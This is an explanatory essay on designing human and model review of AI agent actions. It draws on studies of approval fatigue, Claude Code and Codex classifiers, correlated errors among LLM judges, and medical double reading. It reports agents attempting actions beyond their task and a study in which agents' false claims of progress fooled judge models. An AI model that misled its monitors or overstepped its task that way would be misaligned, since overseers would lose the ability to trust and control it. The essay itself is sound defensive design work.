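Having fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. A second group decided on only 10 actions selected by a model, including all 7 that went beyond the task. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

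| Method | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when shown | Excessive actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18 | 40% | 40% |
| Model selects what to show | 10 | 46% | 46% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

Seven of the 10 prompts shown to the group with the model were for excessive actions, compared with 7 of 18 when people decided on everything. If people matched their caution to how often a prompt deserved refusal, this group should have been the strictest, but it approved slightly more of the excessive actions. The session took only about 11 minutes, however, so people had little time to learn how reliable the prompts were or to get tired of them.

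The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the resulting requests. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group with rules. Some approvals probably reflected what people wanted, since nearly everyone was happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight.

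Experienced users of Claude Code tend to stop approving each step and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The study suggests growing trust, but adds that some users may just be changing a default setting to suit themselves. These figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes this way.

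Fatigue is another possible reason for the change. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that time pressure, tiredness and too much information had led them to give up reviewing. A designer who treats a long series of approvals as permission to stop asking may therefore be relying on approvals given without review.

Reviewers of finished code show a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), approval rates for proposed changes rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, another coding agent. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. The study's analysis of how much effort reviewers put into their comments suggests habit more than well-founded trust, though the agents may have improved.

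### Sandboxes and classifiers in place of prompts

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside. It removes the need for most prompts because a mistake inside it does little damage. But somebody has to configure it for each new task, and an agent that needs the internet or a shared server has to leave it. If its settings are wrong, the sandbox can fail to contain the agent without warning.

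OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, and a separate agent decides whether an action may cross the sandbox's boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). This reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has clearly authorized (OpenAI, *Running Codex safely*). With auto-review, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

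Claude Code's classifier checks actions in two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and would block 8.5% of ordinary actions if used alone. The second reasons at length about whatever the first flags, which reduces wrongful blocks to 0.4%. But adding the second stage also means missing more dangerous actions. Among 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed by the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

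| Test of the full classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went too far | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 11% missed |

On the last set, the testers missed 86%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the real actions, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users know what they asked for, so they should be better at judging this, if they read the prompt. Anthropic accepts that the classifier may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

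Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. These requests should be rare enough to get some attention.

### A reviewer's daily load

Suppose a monitor checks 2,000 actions a day by a company's agents, and 10 of those actions would do harm. The monitor sends whatever it flags to one reviewer, who needs three minutes to judge each case properly and has two hours a day for the work. On a loose setting, the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, compared with 70% and 0.5% on a strict setting.

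| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Sound actions flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 41% |
| Time needed at three minutes each | 5 hours 27 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Time available for each flag | 66 seconds | 7 minutes |

The loose setting shows the reviewer more harmful actions, but they may stop fewer of them because they have less time for each flag. Suppose a reviewer with enough time stops 90% of the harmful actions they see. Under the strict setting, they stop 6.3 a day. To match that under the loose setting, they have to stop 70% of the nine they see, with about a third of the time they need for each flag and more than nine in ten flags being false alarms. If rushing reduces the share they stop to 50%, they stop only 4.5 a day.

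A designer can look for signs of fatigue in the approval log, although each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign in the log | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Approvals within a few seconds, even for long commands | The reviewer has seen the same command before |
| Approval of nearly every request | Nearly every request is safe |
| Faster approvals late in a shift | The later cases are easier |
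| Growing use of "always allow" | The monitor asks about actions that don't need approval |
| Approval of a planted dangerous request | The prompt did not show what the action would do |

Approval rates are the easiest measure to misread because a high rate doesn't by itself show fatigue. The automatic reviewer in Codex can't get tired, yet it approves around 99% of the actions it receives. Planted requests are more informative because whoever designs them knows the right answer. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did no damage, and a company can test its own reviewers the same way. If the company plants ten such requests in a month, a reviewer who catches 90% of them on average has only about a 7% chance of missing three or more.

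Most teams would first have to start keeping such a log, since only 20% of developers in Wu's survey recorded or audited their agents' actions. When the signs appear, *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. Rotation divides the work among more people, but if 92% of the flags are wrong, the next reviewer will soon learn to click through them too.

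## Reviewing finished work with a second reader

Breast screening is probably the best-studied example of reviewing finished work before anyone acts on it. A radiologist examines a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, and decides whether to recall her for more tests. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which a second radiologist also reads the images before the program sends the result. This interrupts nobody, and any mistake by the first radiologist has not yet reached the patient.

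Some cancers get past both readers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next screen is due. Screening programs use the rate of interval cancers to judge how much their readers miss, although some of these tumors appeared only after the screen. The equivalent for an agent is an error discovered after a reviewer has approved the work, for example through a customer's complaint.

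### What the second radiologist adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 screens in the southern Netherlands for *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018). Two radiologists read each screen blinded, meaning neither saw the other's verdict. The program recalled a woman if either radiologist asked for it.

| | First reader | Added by second reader | Both together |
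|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False positives | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |
| False positives per cancer | 3.8 | 6.5 | 4.1 |

The second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens, and false positives from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. The positive predictive value across all recalls fell only slightly, from 21.0% to 19.7%, but just 13.4% of the recalls the second reader added led to a cancer diagnosis.

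The second readers had to read about 1,200 screens for each cancer they added, compared with about 160 for the first readers. This doesn't mean that the second readers were less skilled. They saw the same healthy women, but the first readers had already found most of the visible cancers.

A second reading may still be worth the cost. Coolen and colleagues report that a screen cost €66 in 2014 and that less than 10% of this went to the radiologists. At that rate, each extra cancer found cost less than about €4,000 in reading time, not counting follow-up of the false positives. That follow-up was also somewhat less invasive, since 69% of the women recalled only by the second reader needed imaging but no biopsy, compared with 59% of the others.

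The benefit is harder to judge. Of the invasive cancers that the second readers added, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those that the first readers found. Finding these cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The study couldn't compare interval cancers with and without a second reader. Radiologists may also read differently when they know that a colleague will look at the same images. Unlike a software monitor, a person who reviews an agent's work first might be less careful if they know that someone else will check it.

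### Blinding and arbitration

English screening centers use arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel settles disagreements between the first two. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,119,191 women at 43 of these centers. The software could show the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's verdict, and did so for about a third of the women.

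When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader did so about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first decision. Second readers seem to have copied some of their colleagues' decisions to recall, but not their decisions against it.

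This matters because an agreed recall usually goes ahead without arbitration. Across all the women, blinded second readers disagreed with 386 of every 1,000 recalls by the first reader, and unblinded second readers disagreed with 330. A second reader who defers to a false alarm removes the check that might have caught it. Similarly, a second monitor that can see the first monitor's flag could let a false flag become a false interruption.

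Centers recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (3.96% against 4.16%), and a larger share of those recalled had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). Blinding may not explain the whole difference, since most centers either always used it or never did. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier decision to copy. The gap between first readers was more than half as large as the gap between second readers, so the blinded centers may have had better readers or different patients. Six centers used both methods, and they also recalled fewer women with blinding, which makes a real effect more likely.

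The effect on cancer detection is unclear. The odds of finding a cancer were 1.03 times as high with blinding as without (95% interval 0.97 to 1.09). Sensitivity was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

Arbitration seems to make a bigger difference than blinding. In the blinded group, the first readers found 3,066 cancers and raised 16,390 false alarms. After the English process of second reading and arbitration, the totals were 3,355 cancers and 11,794 false alarms, which is 9% more cancers and 28% fewer false alarms. The Dutch rule of recalling every disputed case, by contrast, could only add to the false alarms. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of arbitration, because the first readers' total might leave out cancers that they spotted but the arbitrators dismissed.

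Arbitrators sometimes dismiss real cancers. Cooper and colleagues summarize Dutch studies in which blinded double reading had a sensitivity of 83.1% when the program recalled every disputed case. When a third reader settled those cases retrospectively, sensitivity fell to 76%, while the recall rate fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. If a missed error would do serious harm, recalling every disputed case may be the better rule.

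### One reader for most screens in the MASAI trial

Reading every screen twice takes a lot of skilled readers' time, and most screens are normal. Hospitals have long hoped software could replace one of the readers. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) found too little evidence to say whether it could. Software at the time produced about 400 false marks for every true one.

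The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer system in 105,915 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI scored each screen for risk, sent low- and intermediate-risk screens to one radiologist and high-risk screens to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. About 90% of screens went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is about 1.1 readings per screen instead of two, which fits the reported 44% fall in reading work.

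*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main result. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
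| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether a new method was worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The margin was 20%, so the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the standard rate. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed. The result doesn't establish that the method prevents interval cancers, because the difference was 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

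The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of the increase came from finding more cancers at screening rather than fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The AI-supported group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screen without harm from the delay. The expert panel is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

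In the trial, the AI both chose the number of readers and helped them read, so the results don't show that one unaided reader is enough for low-risk work. They do support giving every case one competent reading and saving the second for the cases most likely to need it.

### Double review of an agent's run

The screening evidence suggests the following procedure for an agent.

1. The agent finishes, and the system holds back the result. Anything the agent has already sent or deleted is beyond the reach of this review.
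2. A first monitor reads the user's request and the full trajectory, then records its verdict and the steps that support it.
3. A risk score decides whether the run needs a second review. It should reflect facts such as the size of a code change or the money involved, since a monitor that misses an error will also rate the run as safe.
4. A second monitor reads the same material in a new session, without the first monitor's verdict or reasoning.
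5. If the monitors agree, the system releases the result or sends it back. If they disagree, an arbiter settles the matter, preferably a person or a program that can check the disputed fact.
6. The designer records errors that come to light after release. Their number per 1,000 released runs is the equivalent of the interval cancer rate.

Both monitors need the trajectory because the final reply may look the same whether or not the agent did the work properly. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated customer-support desk, using 100 sound runs and 300 copies with one planted fault each. In 200 of the faulty copies, the final reply was unchanged, for example when the agent issued a correct refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

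A language model that read only the request and reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching sound runs just as often. When the same model received the full trajectory and instructions to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 sound runs. Because the test included only 100 sound runs, the model's actual false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6%.

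There is less evidence for blinding monitors than for blinding radiologists. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier, unreviewed pilot by Song in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and just confirmed them, but the newer paper doesn't rely on that result. In the new experiment, a model that reviewed its work twice in the same conversation did significantly worse than one that reviewed it in a fresh session. A single review in the original conversation was not significantly worse, so the repetition may have done more harm than the shared history. Blinding takes almost no effort with software, so it is worth using until somebody tests it properly.

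### How often language models make the same mistake

A second monitor adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. Two radiologists miss some of the same errors because they had similar training and read the same unclear images. Two language models may have more misses in common, since companies train them on overlapping text with similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The same problem can affect a single monitor, because a model that makes the same mistake as the agent will mark it as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one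 model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself for this reason.

Later studies turned the overlap into a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different providers didn't help, since the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's.

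In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks. The best single model did as well as the whole panel. Across three sets of questions, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. A second reader may therefore add more when the reviewers are people than when they are models. However, Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable interpretations.

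These studies used short questions with a few possible answers. Song's experiment is closer to reviewing finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then used separate sessions to plant five errors in each. Reviewers had to find the errors without seeing the conversation that produced the work.

| Reviews | Planted errors matched, of 150 |
|---|---|
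| One by the model that wrote the work | 56 |
| Two by that model, in separate sessions | 64 |
| One by that model and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 |

A second review by the same model found eight more errors, while one by GPT-5.4 found 29 more. If the two models' reviews had been independent, they would together have found about 96 errors. Both models missed the same 65 errors, so agreement between reviewers doesn't mean the work is sound.

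The mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from pairing different models. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 planted errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that chance could explain. A small model from a third developer did no better than the model that wrote the work. The scores may also be biased against some reviewers, because a program matched their comments to the planted errors, and the material was in Korean while many of the comments were in English.

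False positives were common. Fewer than three in ten of GPT-5.4's comments matched a planted error, although some of the others may have described real defects. About 9% of the false positives from outside models seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often in comments claiming that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A second monitor from another company can therefore add mistakes as well as insight, so the arbiter should be able to look up facts such as whether a tool exists.

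### Choosing the second monitor and settling disagreements

Shared errors reduce the gain from a second monitor in a simple way. Suppose that each monitor misses a share *m* of faulty runs and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. Both miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m), so the second monitor catches an additional

(1 − ρ) m (1 − m)

of the faulty runs. With a correlation of 0.56, the second monitor loses 56% of the benefit that an independent one would bring. The same formula applies to false flags, with the false-positive rate in place of *m*. If both correlations are equal, shared errors leave the number of false flags per extra error unchanged, but the designer pays for a full second review and gets less from it.

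Suppose 100 of 1,000 finished runs contain an error, and each monitor misses 20% of the faulty runs and flags 5% of the sound ones. Suppose also that the monitors' mistakes have a correlation of 0.56 for both kinds of mistake, and that the arbiter is right nine times in ten. The rules for handling disagreements then compare as follows.

| Rule | Errors caught | False flags | Cases for the arbiter |
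|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor only | 80 | 45 | 0 |
| Act if either monitor flags the run | 87 | 64 | 0 |
| Act only if both flag it | 73 | 26 | 0 |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 86 | 30 | 52 |

Acting on either flag catches seven more errors than one monitor does, but adds about 2.7 false flags for each extra error caught. The first monitor raised about 0.6 false flags for each error it caught. Arbitration catches nearly as many errors with fewer false flags than a single monitor, much as it did in England, but someone has to judge 52 cases carefully. At three minutes each, that would take a reviewer about two and a half hours. If that is too long, the monitors' severity ratings are a poor way to choose which cases to drop. In Song's experiment, reviewers from outside models rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones.

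Reserving the second review for risky runs makes it far more efficient if the risk score predicts errors well. In this example, reviewing all 1,000 runs twice takes about 142 extra reviews for each additional error caught. If the riskiest 100 runs contained half of the errors, reviewing only those twice would take about 28 per additional error. It would catch three or four additional errors instead of seven, with a tenth of the extra reviews. If the score were no better than chance, each additional error would again take about 142.

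A designer can lower the correlation by choosing monitors that behave differently, but their makers' names are a poor guide to which ones do. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how similar 38 models were by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their ordinary answers. On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs of models gave the same wrong answers more often than chance, and this excess was about half as large for the most different pairs as for the most similar ones. The link was fairly weak for any given pair, and nobody has yet used the method to choose monitors. A more direct test would be to have the candidates review the designer's own finished runs, and to count the errors that both miss.

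However, independent judges also need to be accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six frontier models, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest models alone reached 93.3%, although they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

The second reader could also be something other than a language model. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* summarizes a Swedish study in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI led to 4% more cancers found and 4% fewer recalls. For an agent, the equivalent might be a set of fixed rules or a person.

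Even a different kind of second reader helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Mohammadi also tested a rule checker, which caught 200 of the 300 planted faults with no false alarms. The language model that checked each step caught 257. Together they would have caught 259, because almost all the faults the model missed were invented promises in the agent's reply, which the rule checker didn't check. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the same model brought no measurable gain either. A better second reader for that agent would compare each promise in the reply with the company's policy and the agent's recorded actions.

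## Deciding when a second opinion is shown

A second opinion can come before or after the person deciding has formed a view, and before or after the decision has taken effect. A radiologist who has written a report but not sent it has already formed a view, and a colleague can still correct the report before it affects the patient. When a manager first opens an agent's payment record the next morning, the agent has already sent the money, even though the manager has not yet formed a view. A second opinion may bias someone who has not yet thought about the case, and it can correct less once the decision has taken effect.

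### AI advice before or after the clinician's own answer

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing physicians an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own, in a randomized trial of 70 American physicians. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. One group of 27 read a customized GPT-4's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered using their usual resources, such as Google and medical databases, then gave the AI both the case and their answers and decided whether to revise.

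In one trial, physicians scored 85% on average when they used the AI from the start and 82% when they first answered on their own. The second group averaged 75% before using the AI, so it helped in either order. The 3-point gap between the orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). These are the answers that would affect a patient's care, but they counted for only four of the scale's 19 points. This was also one of several secondary comparisons, so the advantage needs confirming in another trial.

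Physicians still changed many answers when the AI's advice came second. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the advice sometimes led physicians to abandon a better answer. The AI-second group also took about a minute longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Without the six members of that group who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

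The preprint gives the AI's score without a physician as 90% in its summary and 87% in its results. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026, has the same mismatch. It also reports a median of 89.5%, so 90% may be the rounded median and 87% the mean. With either figure, the physicians did no better with the AI than the AI did alone.

### When the AI reads the clinician's answer first

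Everett's team instructed the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answer. To find out whether it did, they compared its output with physicians' initial diagnoses in 58 cases. When the AI had received the physician's answer, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 cases, compared with one of 29 when it had received only the case.

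The researchers did this analysis after noticing the pattern in transcripts, and the sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI often repeated the AI-second group's own thinking back to them. This may partly explain why its advice helped them less with the final diagnosis, although the trial can't separate this effect from the order in which the physicians worked.

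A designer could keep both opinions independent by giving the AI only the case, storing its answer, and showing that answer only after the physician has committed to their own. Neither group in the trial was supposed to work this way. Telling the AI to ignore the physician's answer was not enough, so the software has to withhold that answer from the AI.

### Trials of order in imaging

In imaging experiments, the AI usually reads only the image, so the human's answer can't influence it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians and 623 people without medical training to see the AI's suggestion either before or after making their own diagnosis. The physicians named skin diseases from photographs, and the others distinguished melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The researchers chose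 the images so the AI would be right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that a suggested remedy is to make users commit to a hypothesis before the AI's answer appears.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, a study in which physicians thought aloud while diagnosing, supports that remedy. Physicians were most accurate when they saw the advice after making an initial diagnosis, less accurate when they saw it with the case, and least accurate with no advice. Those who diagnosed first were better at telling good advice from bad and gained more from good advice that contradicted their diagnosis.

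People who have committed to an answer may also refuse to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings were present in each. The eight who answered before seeing the AI's answers later revised only 70 of their 10,560. When they disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds only 5% of the time. The AI is old by now, but it was more accurate than the radiologists, so they probably rejected some correct advice.

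On the findings where experts tend to agree, the experiment also shows what each order costs. The table gives the radiologists' accuracy.

| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Showing the AI's verdict at once raised radiologists' accuracy by 2 points when the verdict was right and lowered it by 4 points when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, showing the verdict at once is better when 2a > 4(1 − a), which means the AI must be right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so its early verdicts should have helped slightly. Radiologists who saw them were 91% accurate overall, compared with 90% for the others. The two-thirds threshold is uncertain because the study had so few radiologists. Differences in AI accuracy may still explain why trials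 disagree, since an early opinion from a very accurate AI does little harm even if people follow it blindly.

Average accuracy can be high even when some mistakes are dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers classified 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the later ones.

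Waiting to show the second opinion doesn't remove the danger completely, because a reader can also abandon a correct first impression after seeing a wrong suggestion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study in which researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category and measured both kinds of mistake. Both became less common when the AI explained its recommendation.

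### When a flag is accurate enough to show

A pharmacist who checks a filled prescription does much the same job as a person who reviews a flagged agent action. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of pills with reference images and accepted or rejected each prescription. Half saw an AI's assessment as yes-or-no matches, and the other half also saw how confident the AI was. All 30 did another 100 checks without the AI.

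| Share of correct decisions | No AI | Yes-or-no assessment | Assessment with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, and the AI advised rejecting them | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pills, but the AI advised rejecting them | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

With the yes-or-no display, a correct flag improved decisions by 10.6 points and a false flag worsened them by 13.4. If both mistakes matter equally, showing the flag helps only when its positive predictive value is above

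13.4/(10.6 + 13.4) ≈ 56%

The threshold falls to 36% when the AI shows its confidence. These estimates are rough because the pills the AI had trouble identifying may also have been harder for people to recognize.

The hypothetical monitor whose flags are right 27% of the time would fail both tests. A reviewer would make fewer mistakes on the flagged cases if the flags were hidden. But if missing an error is five times as bad as stopping sound work, the threshold for the yes-or-no display drops to about 20%, and the flag becomes worth showing. In Lester's experiment, the advice always appeared alongside the pills, so we can't tell from it whether a false flag would do less damage if the pharmacist saw it only after making a first decision.

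### Second opinions before and after treatment begins

Second opinions on cancer treatment show how much a review can change a decision that is still open. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 120 patients who came to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York for a second opinion on another doctor's treatment plan. None had started treatment, except for some patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, who had received up to one cycle of drugs.

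Specialists judged that the second opinion improved the expected outcome for 42 patients and worsened it for two. In 21 of those 42 cases, it led to a smaller operation or none. Nine patients moved from treatment to observation. These changes were valuable because nobody had operated yet, and the same advice might have been useless a month later.

The benefit may be smaller than it looks because the specialists worked at the hospital whose advice they were judging, and they estimated outcomes rather than measuring them. Patients who seek a second opinion may also have more doubtful plans than other patients.

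Delay harmed one of the 120 patients, whose tumor bled while treatment was on hold for the second opinion. The patient needed a transfusion. Pausing an agent can also do harm when the task is urgent, such as closing a security hole that attackers are already using.

The specialists who gave second opinions corrected the diagnosis in 13 of the 42 cases. In the other 29, they agreed with the diagnosis but recommended a different treatment. A reviewer of an agent's work should therefore check the plan as well as the facts behind it. For example, an agent may correctly find that a database contains duplicate records but choose a reckless way to remove them.

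A second opinion can take months if nobody has planned for it. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, followed 173 patients at a hospital in Utrecht, most of whom had long-running complaints such as fatigue or abdominal pain. Half waited more than 97 days between their last visit to the previous doctor and their first visit for the second opinion, and a quarter waited more than 248. Those who received a diagnosis then waited a median of 64 days for it. Together the two medians come to about five months, though adding medians gives only an approximate total.

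The late opinions were still useful to some patients. Doctors made a new diagnosis for 13% and began or changed treatment for 56%, and 28% of patients ended with fewer symptoms or none. There was no comparison group, so some of these patients might have improved anyway. Doctors also repeated 89% of the standard blood tests and 23–33% of the scans, endoscopies and tissue tests. An agent's reviewer can avoid most such repetition if the system saves the results of every tool call with the trajectory.

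Whether to hold an agent's result for review depends on how much time people lose by waiting for it. Suppose that 10% of results contain an error, a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, and each one takes an hour longer to correct after release than before. Reviewing before release then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes per result, so a hold is worthwhile if the people waiting lose less time than that. If an error would be irreversible after release, the harm would be much greater than an hour of extra work, and even a long hold can be worthwhile.

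Releasing a result as "provisional" is a weak compromise. People start relying on it, and whoever released it may be as reluctant to take it back as the clinicians in Nairobi were.

### What a monitor should read first

An agent's explanation can mislead a monitor, just as an early opinion can mislead a radiologist. *Gaming the Judge* tested this with language models that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. In one task, an agent had to find a hotel package starting on March 30, but it clicked March 31. The judge marked the run as a failure. The researchers then rewrote the agent's reasoning to say that it had selected March 30, without changing its actions, and the judge marked the run as a success.

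Across 800 trajectories, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that invented claims of progress misled the judges most, while confident wording alone had a smaller effect. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Researchers wrote the false claims to deceive, so ordinary agents may mislead a monitor less often.

Removing the reasoning altogether also caused errors, because the judges then recognized fewer of the successful runs, by up to 13 percentage points. A monitor that never reads the agent's explanation may therefore cause more false interruptions, since a sound action can look strange until the agent gives its reason. Despite this risk, the classifier in Claude Code works without the explanation, as protection against persuasion.

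A designer could try to get both benefits by giving the monitor the explanation in a second pass. *Gaming the Judge* compares judges with and without the reasoning but doesn't test this order, so the following procedure is a proposal.

1. The monitor receives the user's request, the agent's actions and the results, and records a verdict with the steps that support it.
2. If it finds no problem, the review ends there, and the explanation has no chance to influence it.
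3. If it flags the run, a separate call to the model receives the flag and the agent's explanation, and looks for evidence in the record that would justify the action.
4. The monitor withdraws the flag only if it finds that evidence. The agent's word is not enough.

Suppose an agent issues a refund without looking up whether the customer is eligible. The first pass flags the missing check. The agent's explanation is that a supervisor approved the refund earlier in the conversation. The monitor looks for the supervisor's message in the record. It withdraws the flag if the message is there, which avoids a false interruption, and keeps the flag if it isn't.

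The two passes need separate calls because, as in Everett's trial, a model may use text it has received even when instructed to wait. The second pass can only remove flags, so it won't recover errors that the first pass missed. To catch those, the designer would also have to read the reasoning of unflagged runs, since an agent sometimes states a bad plan before acting on it.

### What a human reviewer should see first

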